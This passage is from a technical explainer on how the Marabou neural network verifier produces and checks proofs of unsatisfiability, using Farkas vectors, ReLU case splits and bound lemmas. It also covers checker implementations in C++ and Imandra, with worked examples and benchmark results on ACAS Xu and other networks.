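wᵤ(x)ᵀ·A·V + x ≤ u′(x) and wₗ(x)ᵀ·A·V + x ≥ l′(x).

1. At the start all vectors are zero, and the two statements reduce to x ≤ u(x) and x ≥ l(x).
2. Now suppose that both statements hold for every variable and that the solver tightens the upper bound of x with the row x = c₁·q₁ + … + cₖ·qₖ. The update formula turns wᵤ(x)ᵀ·A·V + x into a sum of vector terms plus c₁·q₁ + … + cₖ·qₖ − x + x.
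3. The two copies of x at the end cancel. Each remaining cⱼ·qⱼ joins the vector term with the same coefficient, which gives cⱼ·(wᵤ(qⱼ)ᵀ·A·V + qⱼ) if cⱼ is positive and cⱼ·(wₗ(qⱼ)ᵀ·A·V + qⱼ) if it is negative.
4. By assumption, the first kind of term is at most cⱼ·u′(qⱼ). The second is at most cⱼ·l′(qⱼ), because cⱼ is negative.
5. The sum of these limits is exactly the new u′(x). The argument for lower bounds is the same with the directions reversed.

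The bound derived from the vector may be tighter than the one the solver recorded. Suppose g = x1, h = x1 and z = g − h, with x1 in [2, 3]. Interval propagation gives z ≤ 3 − 2 = 1 because it bounds g and h separately. The vector for this bound combines the three rows so that x1 cancels, which gives z ≤ 0.

The induction also covers cases where the coefficient of x in wᵤ(x)ᵀ·A·V is not −1. In all the examples above it is −1, so adding x removes it from the right-hand side. But if the solver tightened some qⱼ using a bound on x, and then uses qⱼ to tighten x, the vector for qⱼ already contains x and the coefficient can differ.

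Consider the rows 0.5·q − p = 0 and p + r − q = 0, with p in [0, 10], q in [0, 20] and r in [0, 2]. The second row gives q ≤ 10 + 2 = 12 with the vector (0, 1). The first row then gives p ≤ 6, and its vector is 0.5·(0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 0.5). The combination of rows is −0.5·p + 0.5·r, so adding p leaves

p = 0.5·p + 0.5·r ≤ 5 + 1 = 6.

So p appears on both sides, and the calculation has to use p's own ground bound. In general, if x has coefficient c in the combination, the right-hand side contains (c + 1)·x. An upper bound uses u(x) when c + 1 is positive and l(x) when it is negative. A program that assumed c = −1 would drop this term and conclude p ≤ 1, which is false because p = 2, q = 4, r = 2 satisfies both rows.

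In this example the solver could go on tightening forever. The next rounds give p ≤ 4, p ≤ 3 and p ≤ 2.5, and the bound approaches 2 without reaching it. The solver updates wᵤ(p) from (1, 0.5) to (1.5, 0.75) to (1.75, 0.875) instead of adding a new vector to a list at each tightening. Its values approach (2, 1), which gives p = r and so proves p ≤ 2 in one step.

### Storage

The solver stores two vectors of m entries for each of the n variables, a total of 2·n·m numbers regardless of how many bounds it tightens. For an ACAS Xu network before any splits, with 610 variables and 305 rows, this is 372,100 numbers, or about 3 MB in double precision. A scheme that stored one vector per tightening would exceed this after 1,220 tightenings.

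The solver leaves most of these vectors out of the proof. At a leaf, it records only the difference of the two vectors for the contradictory variable. It also saves a vector when a dynamic bound leads to a ReLU lemma.

This saves memory but requires more arithmetic. Computing a new bound from a row with k variables on the right takes k multiplications, while updating its vector can take k·m. The update takes less work when many vectors are still zero, as in the first step of the example, where the solver only had to copy the multiplier of row 1.

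### Case splits and backtracking

A case split changes the ground bounds and may add a row. Each child node inherits its parent's dynamic bounds and vectors, and the vectors gain a zero entry for any new row. The solver resets the vectors to zero for the bounds that the split sets, such as b ≥ 0 in the active phase. This never discards a tighter bound on b, because such a bound would already have fixed the ReLU's phase and made the split unnecessary.

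The inherited vectors remain valid because ground bounds only get tighter down the tree. The two inequalities in the induction hold for every V within the parent's bounds, so they also hold for every V within the child's. A vector may even prove a tighter bound than before. In the running example, before any split, row 2 gives b2 ≤ −2·0 = 0 with the vector (0, 1, 0). If a ReLU lemma later raises the ground lower bound of f1 to 1, the same vector proves b2 ≤ −2, even if the solver still records the bound as 0.

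Backtracking loosens the ground bounds again. In the branch where the first ReLU is inactive, b1 ≤ 0, so the vector (1, 0, 0) proves x2 = x1 − b1 ≥ 2 from row 1. In the active branch, b1 can be as large as 20, and the same vector proves only x2 ≥ −18. Other vectors use rows that exist only in one branch, as wₗ(f1) does with row 4.

When Marabou undoes a split, it restores the earlier state of its proof data, including the previous ground bounds. If a bug left an old bound such as x2 ≥ 2 in place, the solver could report a false contradiction in the active branch. The checker would reject the resulting vector because it evaluates each vector with the ground bounds of the branch that contains it.

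The O(n·m) limit applies to the vectors in use at one node. A solver that copied all of them at every split would have to store one set for each split on the current path.

### Earlier simplex solvers

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) had to explain simplex contradictions before neural network verifiers did. An SMT solver checks whether a logical formula built from statements such as x + y ≤ 2 can be true, and when some of those statements contradict each other, it has to identify which ones. Isac and colleagues cite Necula's *Compiling with Proofs* (1998) as early work on proofs from variants of simplex.

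In *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (2006), Dutertre and de Moura place Necula's algorithm among the incremental methods common at the time. These methods added a tableau row for each new inequality and removed it on backtracking, sometimes after an extra pivot. Each row's slack variable had to be non-negative, so the solver had no list of upper and lower bounds for interval propagation to tighten.

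The 2006 solver is much closer to Marabou's. It introduces a variable for each linear expression, so x + y ≤ 2 becomes the row s = x + y and the bound s ≤ 2. The matrix then stays fixed while the bounds change, and backtracking only has to restore old bounds from a stack. When a row is stuck, the solver returns the bounds responsible. On the both-active leaf these would be x1 ≥ 2, x2 ≤ 1 and b2 ≥ 0, the same three bounds the Farkas vector uses, without the multipliers. The set is minimal, so removing any bound would remove the contradiction. Dutertre and de Moura considered minimality critical because they had seen dramatic speed-ups in earlier solvers that produced minimal explanations.

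Isac and colleagues write that neither this solver nor Avis and Kaluzny's method for producing Farkas vectors explicitly supports dynamic tightening. The 2006 solver does compute bounds from tableau rows, much as interval propagation does, but it uses them only to settle statements already in the formula. For example, if the formula contains s ≤ 5 and a row implies s ≤ 3, the solver can mark s ≤ 5 as true and list the bounds that imply it. It would not record a bound like f1 ≥ 1 in the running example, because that bound does not occur in the query. In a ReLU verifier, such bounds are often the ones that let the solver avoid a split.

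## How are ReLU case splits and ReLU bound lemmas proved?

A Farkas vector proves that one leaf has no solution. To prove the whole query UNSAT, the solver must also show that the leaves cover every possible run of the network and justify every bound it inferred through a ReLU. Marabou does both with a proof tree that has the same shape as the search. Each inner node is a case split on one ReLU, each leaf holds a Farkas vector, and any node can also hold bound lemmas. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the solver builds this tree as it runs, adding nodes whenever it makes a case split and a vector whenever it learns a lemma or closes a subquery.

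### What a split adds to the proof

In the 2022 scheme of Isac and colleagues, a ReLU split creates two children. The inactive child gets the ground bounds b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0, while the active child gets the ground bound b ≥ 0 and the row b − f = 0. Both children inherit their other bounds and rows from the parent.

The tree is a valid proof because every solution of a parent is also a solution of at least one of its children. If b is negative, f is 0 and the solution satisfies the inactive child. Otherwise, f equals b and the solution satisfies the active child. A solution with b = 0 satisfies both, which is fine because the children only have to cover all the cases. So if neither child has a solution, the parent has none, and applying this from the leaves upward shows that the original query is UNSAT.

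The tree for the running example has five nodes:

| Node | New row | Ground bounds from the split | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| root | none | none | split on the first ReLU |
| first ReLU inactive | none | b1 ≤ 0, f1 ≤ 0 | (−1, 0, 0) |
| first ReLU active | b1 − f1 = 0 | b1 ≥ 0 | split on the second ReLU |
| first active, second inactive | none | b2 ≤ 0, f2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| both active | b2 − f2 = 0 | b2 ≥ 0 | (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

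The solver built these three vectors while tightening bounds, and each works only because a split supplies one of its bounds. At the root, for instance, b1 can be as large as 20, so (−1, 0, 0) gives an upper bound of 19, which proves nothing. After the split, b1 ≤ 0 lowers that upper bound to −1.

Isac and colleagues note that the same query may have many proof trees. If the solver splits on the second ReLU first, the tree for this query needs only two leaves. The inactive leaf closes with (0, 0, 1), as before. In the active leaf, row 4 is b2 − f2 = 0, and adding rows 2, 3 and 4 gives −2·f1 − y, which is at most 0 − 0.25. This tree doesn't use the inputs. The first ReLU's phase is irrelevant because the second ReLU's input, −2·f1, can never be positive. The solver doesn't have this information in advance, and its proof reflects the splits it happened to make.

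### Why some inferences need a lemma

Most solvers would not split on this query, because bound tightening already fixes the phases of both ReLUs. But two of the steps, from b1 ≥ 1 to f1 ≥ 1 and from b2 ≤ −2 to f2 ≤ 0, rely on a ReLU constraint.

No Farkas vector can prove f1 ≥ 1 at the root. A Farkas vector combines rows and bounds, so it can only prove statements that hold for every solution of the linear part of the query. In its first run, simplex found a solution of the linear part with b1 = 1 and f1 = 0. None of the three rows connects b1 to f1. After a split, the active child has a row that does, and there the vector (1, 0, 0, 1) proves f1 ≥ 1.

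Isac and colleagues handle bounds inferred through a ReLU in two ways, depending on whether the tableau already contains the equation f = b. If it does, the solver treats the inference like any other tightening and updates a vector. If not, it records a bound lemma and makes the new bound a ground bound for direct use in later vectors.

### The five rules

A lemma has to follow one of a fixed list of rules, which the solver and the checker must share. Isac and colleagues give five for a constraint f = ReLU(b):

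| Known bound | Inferred bound | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| f ≥ c, with c > 0 | b ≥ c | a positive output means that the ReLU is active, so b = f |
| b ≥ c, with c > 0 | f ≥ c | a positive input means that the ReLU is active, so f = b |
| f ≤ c | b ≤ c | b is never larger than f |
| b ≤ c, with c ≤ 0 | f ≤ 0 | the ReLU is inactive, so f = 0 |
| b ≤ c, with c > 0 | f ≤ c | f is either 0 or b, and neither is larger than c |

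The conditions on c are necessary. Every ReLU output satisfies f ≥ 0, so if the first rule allowed c = 0, the solver could infer b ≥ 0 for every neuron and would never consider an inactive phase. Similarly, b ≤ −2 does not imply f ≤ −2, because f is 0 whenever b is negative.

The third rule is useful when the solver derives a bound on a neuron's output from a later layer. Isac and colleagues give the example of a ReLU whose input b and output f both have upper bound 7. If the solver derives f ≤ 5, it can then derive b ≤ 5.

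The first and third rules carry bounds backwards, from a neuron's output to its input, and the others carry them forwards. The running example also has a backward proof, with one lemma and no splits. The vector (0, 0, −1) selects row 3 and gives f2 = y ≥ 0.25, so b2 ≥ 0.25 by the first rule. The vector (0, 1, 0) then gives −2·f1 − b2, which is at most −0.25, so the query is UNSAT.

### What a lemma contains and where it holds

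A lemma uses a rule to get a derived bound from a causing bound that the solver already has. The causing bound needs its own proof, usually a Farkas vector over the ground bounds at that point. In the lemma that derives f1 ≥ 1 from b1 ≥ 1, the vector (1, 0, 0) proves the causing bound b1 ≥ 1, and the rule is that a positive lower bound on b is also a lower bound on f.

In the 2024 Imandra checker, Desmartin and colleagues store a lemma as seven items: the causing bound's variable, type (upper or lower) and value, the same three items for the derived bound, and the vector. The lemma doesn't include the name of the rule, so the checker searches its list for a rule that connects the two bounds.

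Lemmas must be proved in order because the first two rules are converses of each other, so two lemmas could otherwise each be derived from the other. For instance, f1 ≥ 5 would follow from b1 ≥ 5, and b1 ≥ 5 from f1 ≥ 5, even though b1 can be at most 4. The vector for each lemma may therefore use only ground bounds that existed before that lemma. In their 2025 work on shrinking proofs, Isac and colleagues number the lemmas chronologically, and their analysis lets each lemma depend only on lower-numbered ones.

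A lemma holds at the node where the solver learned it and at its descendants, but it may be false elsewhere because its vector may use bounds from the splits above it. Suppose the network had a third neuron with b3 = x1 − x2 − 1, and the input ranges allowed b1 to be positive or negative. In the branch where the first ReLU is inactive, b1 ≤ 0 gives b3 ≤ −1, and a lemma gives f3 ≤ 0. In the active branch, b1 could be 3, which makes both b3 and f3 equal to 2. A lemma at the root has no splits above it, so it holds throughout the tree.

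A lemma that fixes a ReLU's phase replaces a case split that has one trivial branch. The solver could prove f1 ≥ 1 by splitting on the first ReLU, closing the inactive branch with (−1, 0, 0), and continuing in the active branch. The lemma gives the same bound without adding nodes to the tree. The rules for f ≤ c and for b ≤ c with c > 0 do not fix a phase, and they hold in both phases.

### The example without a split

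With the rules in place, the solver can follow the bounds from the inputs forwards and close the query at the root:

| Step | Vector | What the vector proves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| lemma 1 | (1, 0, 0) | b1 = x1 − x2 ≥ 1 | f1 ≥ 1 |
| lemma 2 | (0, 1, 0) | b2 = −2·f1 ≤ −2 | f2 ≤ 0 |
| contradiction | (0, 0, 1) | f2 − y ≤ −0.25 | UNSAT |

The second vector uses only row 2 to prove b2 ≤ −2, because the first lemma has made f1 ≥ 1 a ground bound. In the both-active leaf of the tree, the proof of the same bound also needed rows 1 and 4. Those rows are unnecessary here because the lemma's own proof already contains the steps leading to f1 ≥ 1.

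This proof has one node and three vectors, while the tree has five nodes and three vectors. The difference is slight on such a small network, but on a large one a split can double the remaining work, because the solver must deal with all the other undecided ReLUs in both branches.

The first lemma is unnecessary. With only the original bound f1 ≥ 0, the vector (0, 1, 0) still proves b2 ≤ 0, which is enough for the second lemma. A solver that tightens bounds layer by layer will record f1 ≥ 1 anyway, because the bounds needed for the contradiction are not yet known. Later work removes such lemmas from the finished proof.

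### An extra variable for each ReLU

The five rules lose some information. Once the solver derives b1 ≥ 1, the first ReLU must be active, so f1 equals b1. But a lemma can only express a bound, and the bounds 1 ≤ f1 ≤ 4 allow f1 and b1 to differ.

This can matter when a later layer combines several neurons. Suppose the first layer had another neuron with b3 = x1, and the network had an output z = f1 − f3. Both ReLUs are active for every allowed input, so z = (x1 − x2) − x1 = −x2, which is at most 1. From the bounds f1 ≤ 4 and f3 ≥ 2, the solver gets only z ≤ 2. If the query requires z ≥ 1.5, the solver must do more rounds of tightening or make a split to show that there is no solution.

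Later papers on Marabou avoid this by adding an auxiliary variable to every ReLU, with the equation

a = f − b.

In their 2025 paper, Isac and colleagues set its initial lower bound to 0 and its initial upper bound to u(f) − l(b). For the running example this is 20 − (−20) = 40 for both ReLUs. The three original rows stay as they are, and there are two new ones:

- row 4: f1 − b1 − a1 = 0
- row 5: f2 − b2 − a2 = 0

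Since f = max(b, 0), the new variable a = f − b equals max(−b, 0), which is ReLU(−b). For example, b = 3 gives f = 3 and a = 0, while b = −3 gives f = 0 and a = 3. The constraint f = ReLU(b) is therefore equivalent to the linear conditions b = f − a, f ≥ 0 and a ≥ 0, together with the nonlinear condition that at least one of f and a is 0.

A case split no longer needs a new row. The active child gets b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, which makes f = b because a ≥ 0 already holds. The inactive child gets b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0 as before. In 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used this in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* to write a split as a function from the parent's bounds to both children's bounds. They proved in Imandra that the two children cover every solution of the parent.

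The proof trees can also contain splits on a single variable, where one child gets x ≤ k and the other gets x ≥ k for some constant k. The solver could split the running example at x2 = 0, for instance. Such a split involves no ReLU, and it covers every solution because any number is at most k or at least k.

All the vectors in a proof now have the same length, because the number of rows never changes. The three leaves of the example's tree become:

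| Leaf | Vector | Sum of the rows | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| first ReLU inactive | (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | −x1 + x2 + b1 | −1 |
| first active, second inactive | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | f2 − y | −0.25 |
| both active | (−2, 1, 0, 2, 0) | −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 − 2·a1 | −2 |

The fourth entry of the last vector is now 2 instead of −2 because row 4 has the opposite sign. The sum also contains −2·a1, which is at most 0 because a1 ≥ 0. The bound a1 ≥ 0 holds at the root, so the vector would close this leaf even if the solver had never split on the first ReLU. The linear part of the query now includes f1 ≥ b1 in both phases of the ReLU. The earlier encoding could express this only through a split or a lemma.

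The newer encoding starts with a larger tableau. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so its tableau starts with 605 rows instead of 305 and 910 variables instead of 610. In the earlier encoding, a leaf had 305 rows plus one for every active phase on the path to it. Isac and colleagues state in the 2025 paper that avoiding new equations is known to improve performance in practice.

### From five rules to eight

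With a third variable, there are more bounds to pass around. Desmartin and colleagues list eight rules in their 2024 paper:

| Known bound | Inferred bound | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| f ≤ c | b ≤ c | b = f − a, and a is never negative |
| a ≤ c | b ≥ −c | b = f − a, and f is never negative |
| b ≤ c, with c ≥ 0 | f ≤ c | f = max(b, 0) |
| b ≥ c, with c ≤ 0 | a ≤ −c | a = max(−b, 0) |
| f ≥ c, with c > 0 | a ≤ 0 | f and a cannot both be positive |
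| a ≥ c, with c > 0 | f ≤ 0 | f and a cannot both be positive |
| b ≥ 0 | a ≤ 0 | the ReLU is active |
| f ≥ c, with c < 0 | f ≥ 0 | a ReLU's output is never negative |

The first six rules form three pairs. Swapping f with a, and b with −b, turns each rule into its partner, because a is the ReLU of −b. The rule for b ≥ 0 is the c = 0 case of the rule for b ≥ c. The last rule only raises a lower bound that was too loose.

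The rules that start from f ≤ c and a ≤ c aren't strictly necessary either, because a Farkas vector could prove them from the equation b = f − a and the lower bounds of a and f. The four rules between them need a lemma because they depend on the fact that f or a is 0.

Two of the 2022 rules are missing from this list, and a third now covers fewer cases, but the solver can still reach all their conclusions:

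- If b ≥ c with c > 0, the equation f = b + a gives f ≥ c directly, with no lemma.
- If f ≥ c with c > 0, a lemma gives a ≤ 0, and then b = f − a gives b ≥ c.
- If b ≤ c with c < 0, the equation a = f − b gives a ≥ −c, which is positive, and a lemma gives f ≤ 0.

The solver can also infer a ≤ 0 from b ≥ c with c > 0, by first deriving f ≥ c. The five rules could not express this step. In the example with z = f1 − f3, the equations give z = −x2 + a1 − a3. With the lemma a1 ≤ 0 and the ground bound a3 ≥ 0, one Farkas vector now proves z ≤ 1.

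The running example needs only one lemma in the new encoding, even if the solver insists on the tight bounds. The vector (2, −1, 0, −2, 1) proves

a2 = 2·x1 − 2·x2 + 2·a1 + f2 ≥ 4 − 2 + 0 + 0 = 2.

Since a2 is positive, a lemma gives f2 ≤ 0, and the vector (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) closes the root. The vector now includes the step from b1 to f1, which used to be a lemma.

Desmartin and colleagues proved in Imandra that each of the eight rules is sound, meaning that every solution satisfying the known bound also satisfies the inferred one. Imandra found all eight proofs automatically. The soundness theorem in the 2025 version covers trees of splits and Farkas vectors. For that version's experiments, the team turned off Marabou's proofs of ReLU bound lemmas.

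### LeakyReLU and max pooling

Isac and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that the approach generalises to any piecewise-linear function, with each split having one child per linear piece. The solver needs the split and a list of sound bound rules, and the checker needs the same list. The Farkas vectors stay the same because they apply only to the linear part.

A LeakyReLU returns b when b ≥ 0 and α·b when b < 0, where α is a small positive slope such as 0.1. Its inactive child needs the equation f = α·b instead of f = 0. This can be expressed as a bound change by adding a second auxiliary variable for f − α·b, which is also never negative, and setting its upper bound to 0 in the inactive child. The bound rules are simpler than for a ReLU because the function always increases, so an upper or lower bound on b gives a bound of the same type on f, and vice versa.

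If both neurons in the running example were LeakyReLUs with slope 0.1, the lower bounds of f1 and f2 would be −2, since b1 and b2 can be as low as −20. The first lemma still gives f1 ≥ 1 and row 2 still gives b2 ≤ −2, but the second lemma now gives f2 ≤ −0.2. The vector (0, 0, 1) closes the root with −0.2 − 0.25 = −0.45. This time the first lemma is necessary, because with only f1 ≥ −2 the solver would get b2 ≤ 4 and could not rule out a positive f2.

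Max pooling returns the largest of several inputs, f = max(p1, …, pk). The auxiliary variables are f − p1, …, f − pk, none of which can be negative. A split has k children (four for a 2 × 2 pooling window), and child i sets the upper bound of f − pi to 0, so that f equals pi. Because the other auxiliary variables are nonnegative, pi is then at least as large as every other input. The children cover all cases because the maximum always equals one of the inputs.

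The rule for an upper bound on f needs more than one causing bound. For example, if f = max(p1, p2), p1 ≤ 3 and p2 ≤ 5, then f ≤ 5, but proving this requires proofs of both input bounds. In the 2022 format, a lemma can have a vector for each bound it uses. The lemma type in the 2024 Imandra checker, which supports only ReLU, can hold only one vector.

Marabou's proof production supports max pooling and LeakyReLU. One benchmark in the 2025 paper by Isac and colleagues is a newly trained network that uses both, and the solver produced proofs for its queries. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid have no linear pieces, so no finite set of splits makes them linear. The 2022 paper left them for future work.

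## What does the checker verify, and what happens when a step fails?

A finished proof holds a copy of the query, a tree of case splits, and a vector for every lemma and every leaf. The checker reads it together with the user's query and accepts only if every part passes. It never pivots, chooses a split or searches for a better bound. Isac and colleagues set out the procedure in 2022, and later checkers keep its outline:

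1. Compare the rows, bounds and ReLU constraints at the root of the tree with the query.
2. Walk the tree depth first. Each child starts with its parent's rows and bounds and adds those of its own phase.
3. At every node, go through the lemmas in order. For each one, confirm that its vector proves the causing bound from the current bounds, and that an allowed rule leads from there to the derived bound. Then add the derived bound to the current bounds.
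4. At every inner node, confirm that the children are the two phases of one ReLU in the query.
5. At every leaf, combine the rows with the leaf's vector, compute the largest value of the result within the current bounds, and confirm that it is negative.

A small change to the running example shows what each check prevents. Suppose a user asks about outputs y in [0, 0.5] instead of [0.25, 0.5]. This query is SAT, because the network returns 0 for every allowed input. A buggy solver might still report UNSAT and write a false proof, which could go wrong in several places:

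- The root of the proof could contain the old range [0.25, 0.5]. Every vector would then pass, but the proof would be about a different query. Only the comparison at the root catches this.
- The tree could lack the leaf where the first ReLU is active and the second inactive. The vectors at the other two leaves still work, because neither uses y. Only the check on the children catches this.
- The proof could include a lemma that derives b2 ≥ 0 from f2 ≥ 0. Together with the valid lemma f1 ≥ 1, row 2 then gives −2·f1 − b2 ≤ −2, an apparent contradiction. Every vector is correct, but the rule requires a positive lower bound on f2.
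- The tree could be complete, with the old vector for row 3 at the leaf that has the solution. The largest value of f2 − y there is now 0 − 0 = 0, which isn't negative, so the check on the leaf fails.

### What the user still has to trust

Isac and colleagues propose treating the checker as trusted code, which is common practice for solvers that produce proofs. The checker mostly walks a tree and adds up multiples of rows, so a person can review it far more easily than Marabou's simplex engine, splitting rules and bound propagation. Bugs in those parts can produce an invalid proof, but a correct checker will reject it.

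The user still has to trust the checker's code, the compiler, and the ReLU rules that programmers write into the checker by hand. The query also has to describe the intended network and property. Marabou simplifies each query before it starts writing the proof, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

The checker's arithmetic is easier to trust than the solver's, partly because it only multiplies, adds and compares, and without division it avoids the magnified rounding errors that pivots can cause. The checker also works from the original rows for every vector.

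Avoiding division also makes exact arithmetic simpler. Every finite floating-point number is an integer multiplied or divided by a power of two, and sums and products of such numbers have the same form. A checker with enough digits can therefore store every intermediate result exactly. Division can produce numbers like 1/3, which don't have that form.

Marabou's native C++ checker uses ordinary floating-point numbers, so it can still make mistakes. In double precision, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶. If the terms of a leaf's sum are 1, 10¹⁶, −10¹⁶ and −0.5, adding them in that order gives −0.5 instead of the true sum, 0.5, and the checker would accept a vector that proves nothing. Few real queries have terms this large, but the same error can happen with terms of ordinary size when the true largest value is extremely close to zero.

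### How often leaves failed in 2022

Isac and colleagues tested proof production on 180 queries, covering four properties for each of 45 ACAS Xu networks. They turned off the bound propagation components that could not yet produce proofs. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 queries, whose proof trees had a total of over 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per query. The checker rejected the vectors of 77 leaves, roughly one in 19,000.

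Of the 113 queries, 97 had no failed leaf. One failure makes a proof incomplete, so the other 16 queries (14%) lacked a complete proof even though almost all of their leaves passed. Typically only a few leaves failed per query, but one query had many failures. The team guessed that this query had some inherent numerical difficulty, such as equations with very small coefficients. When Isac and colleagues ran the same kind of test for their 2025 work on shrinking proofs, a single ACAS Xu query again either failed certification or ran out of memory. They suspect that Marabou is numerically unstable on it.

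### What a failed leaf means

When a leaf fails, its vector doesn't prove a contradiction. The leaf may still contain one, but the checker can't determine whether the vector is wrong or no contradiction exists.

The leaf may be UNSAT even though its vector is flawed. For example, if b1 has a loose upper bound of 20,000, the rounded vector (−2.001, 1, 0, −2, 0) fails on the both-active leaf, but the exact vector still works.

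The solver may instead have closed a leaf that has a solution. In the earlier example where the query requires b1 ≤ 1, a solver that has rounded a coefficient of row 1 up may report UNSAT with the vector (−1, 0, 0). The checker uses the original row, finds that −x1 + x2 + b1 can be as large as −2 + 1 + 1 = 0, and rejects the vector. No other vector would work either, because the leaf has a solution.

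To find out which case applies, Isac and colleagues pass the failed leaf to an SMT solver, since these solvers typically use sound arithmetic. Their checker has an interface to the solver cvc5, which found that all 77 leaves were UNSAT, taking under 20 seconds on each. Marabou's answers on those leaves were therefore right even though the vectors were wrong. This is good evidence for the 113 answers, though it comes from a single family of networks and a version of Marabou with some components turned off.

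If cvc5 had instead found a solution that satisfied every ReLU, that solution would have been a counterexample, and the UNSAT answer would have been false. If the solution had violated some ReLU, it would only have meant that the solver closed the leaf too early. The query could still be UNSAT, but the tree would need at least one more split at that leaf.

SMT solvers perform poorly on whole networks, but leaves are much easier because the splits and lemmas above them have already fixed the phases of many ReLUs, and the linear constraints alone should be contradictory. Isac and colleagues suggest a general strategy of using a fast verifier for most of the problem and a more precise solver for the few small, numerically difficult parts.

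When a leaf is delegated to cvc5 without a proof in return, the user must trust cvc5's result for that leaf, and cvc5 is a much larger program than the checker. Isac and colleagues note that a proof-producing SMT solver could supply a replacement for the flawed part, which would then go into the larger tree. Later work writes Marabou's proofs in a standard format, where such a step can remain as a proof hole, marked as unproved and left to another solver.

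A failed lemma can affect more of the proof than a failed leaf, because every node below it may use the derived bound. The safe response is to leave the bound out. The allowed ranges then stay wider, so some vectors further down may fail, but the checker can't accept anything false. In the running example, the proof at the root doesn't need the lemma f1 ≥ 1, so leaving it out does no harm.

### Rewriting the checker in Imandra

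The C++ checker had not been proved correct, and even a simple checker can have bugs, so Desmartin and colleagues began rewriting it in Imandra in 2023. Proofs in formal verification are often about a mathematical model of a program, and the program itself may behave differently. Imandra avoids this problem by letting users prove theorems about the same code that they run, which is written in a subset of OCaml. It also supports exact real arithmetic and can export the code to OCaml, whose ordinary compiler optimises it.

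The 2023 version has a complete mode, in which the checker verifies every lemma, and a partial mode, in which it uses the derived bounds without checking them. The partial mode is faster but unsafe, since it would accept the false lemma b2 ≥ 0 from the earlier example. Desmartin and colleagues offered this mode because lemmas account for most of a proof's size and checking time.

They also tried two ways of storing vectors. A list is easier to reason about, but finding the nth entry means stepping through all the entries before it. A sparse vector stores its entries in a search tree, which makes access faster. The table gives their checking times in seconds for five ACAS Xu proofs. The C++ checker verifies the lemmas too.

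| Network and property | C++ | Lists, lemmas unchecked | Lists, lemmas checked | Sparse, lemmas unchecked | Sparse, lemmas checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(2,9), property 3 | 5.1 | 167 | 878 | 15 | 4,785 |
| N(2,9), property 4 | 5.7 | 207 | 1,020 | 11 | 8,818 |
| N(3,7), property 3 | 10.6 | 300 | 1,494 | 25 | 1,639 |
| N(5,7), property 3 | 2.6 | 58 | 311 | 50 | 12,276 |
| N(5,9), property 3 | 15.1 | 425 | 2,210 | 31 | 6,265 |

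With lists, checking the lemmas takes about four fifths of the time. Without lemma checks, the sparse-vector version is only two to three times slower than C++ on four of the proofs, but it does less work than the C++ checker. With lemma checks, it is slower than the list version on every proof and takes more than three hours on one. These measured times show the opposite of what Desmartin and colleagues state in one place, that sparse vectors are faster when the checker verifies lemmas and slower when it doesn't. Elsewhere, they name lists as the best option for full checking.

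By then they had proved only some basic facts of linear algebra about the code, such as that multiplying a vector by a constant multiplies its dot products by the same constant. The 2024 version has proofs of the main parts: the test for a leaf, the coverage of ReLU splits, and each of the eight ReLU rules. Desmartin and colleagues left proving the whole algorithm correct to future work.

### What the 2025 version proves

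In 2025, Desmartin and colleagues completed a proof that if the checker accepts a tree of splits and leaves for a given matrix A, bounds u and l, and list of ReLU constraints C, then no assignment satisfies them all.

The proof begins with a leaf. The checker takes the combination of rows given by the leaf's vector and adds a multiple of one bound for each variable. A variable with a positive coefficient c contributes c·(u − x), and one with a negative coefficient contributes |c|·(x − l). Every variable then cancels, and only a constant remains. For the both-active leaf in the newer encoding, the sum is

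(−2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 − 2·a1) + 2·(x1 − 2) + 2·(1 − x2) + (b2 − 0) + 2·(a1 − 0) = −2.

If a solution existed, the first bracket would be 0 and all the other terms would be at least 0, so the sum could not be negative. The checker confirms that every variable's coefficient in the sum is 0 and that the constant is negative. This test requires exact arithmetic because rounding could leave a tiny nonzero coefficient on some variable.

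The rest is an induction over the tree. It relies on the children of a split covering every solution of the parent, which Desmartin and colleagues proved for ReLU splits and for splits on a single variable. Imandra generated the induction scheme automatically, but the team had to supply supporting lemmas, such as one showing that the vectors still have the right lengths after a split.

Some design choices make the proof easier. In the 2024 version, each child in the file has its own copy of the bounds, and the checker has to confirm that these fit the split. In the 2025 version, the file contains only the split, and the checker computes the children's bounds itself. The format also requires every inner node to have two subtrees, so the false proof with the missing leaf isn't a valid input.

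The code that computes the children's bounds replaces old values without comparing them with the new ones. For example, if f2 already had a lower bound of 0.25, the code would still set both of its bounds to 0 in the inactive child. This removes the direct contradiction between 0.25 and 0, so the proof needs a vector that recovers it from another row, as row 3 does in the running example. Replacing the bounds is safe because each new value holds for every solution in that phase. At worst, the checker rejects a proof that it could have accepted.

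The theorem starts from the matrix and the bounds, so it doesn't cover the translation of a network file into those numbers. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the theorem to the original verification problem and to Vehicle, a language for specifying neural networks. Until then, the user has to trust this translation, along with the code that reads the proof file, Imandra and the OCaml compiler.

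The team tested this version on two sets of queries, one about a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide and one about a robot navigation network. The times are averages in seconds per query.

| Benchmark | ReLUs | Proofs checked | Marabou's solving time | C++ check | Imandra check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| collision avoidance | 137 | 276 | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

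The Imandra checker took four to five times as long as Marabou took to solve the queries, and roughly 900 to 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. The team left out 50 proofs of 5 MB or more, so the averages don't include the hardest cases. Desmartin and colleagues again attribute much of the gap to exact arithmetic and their choice of data structures.

Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs. In 2023, the team had hoped to find proofs that the exact checker accepts but the C++ checker wrongly rejects because of rounding. This test found none, but it used small networks and short proofs, where numerical problems are less likely than on the ACAS Xu queries.

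### Which checkers verify bound lemmas

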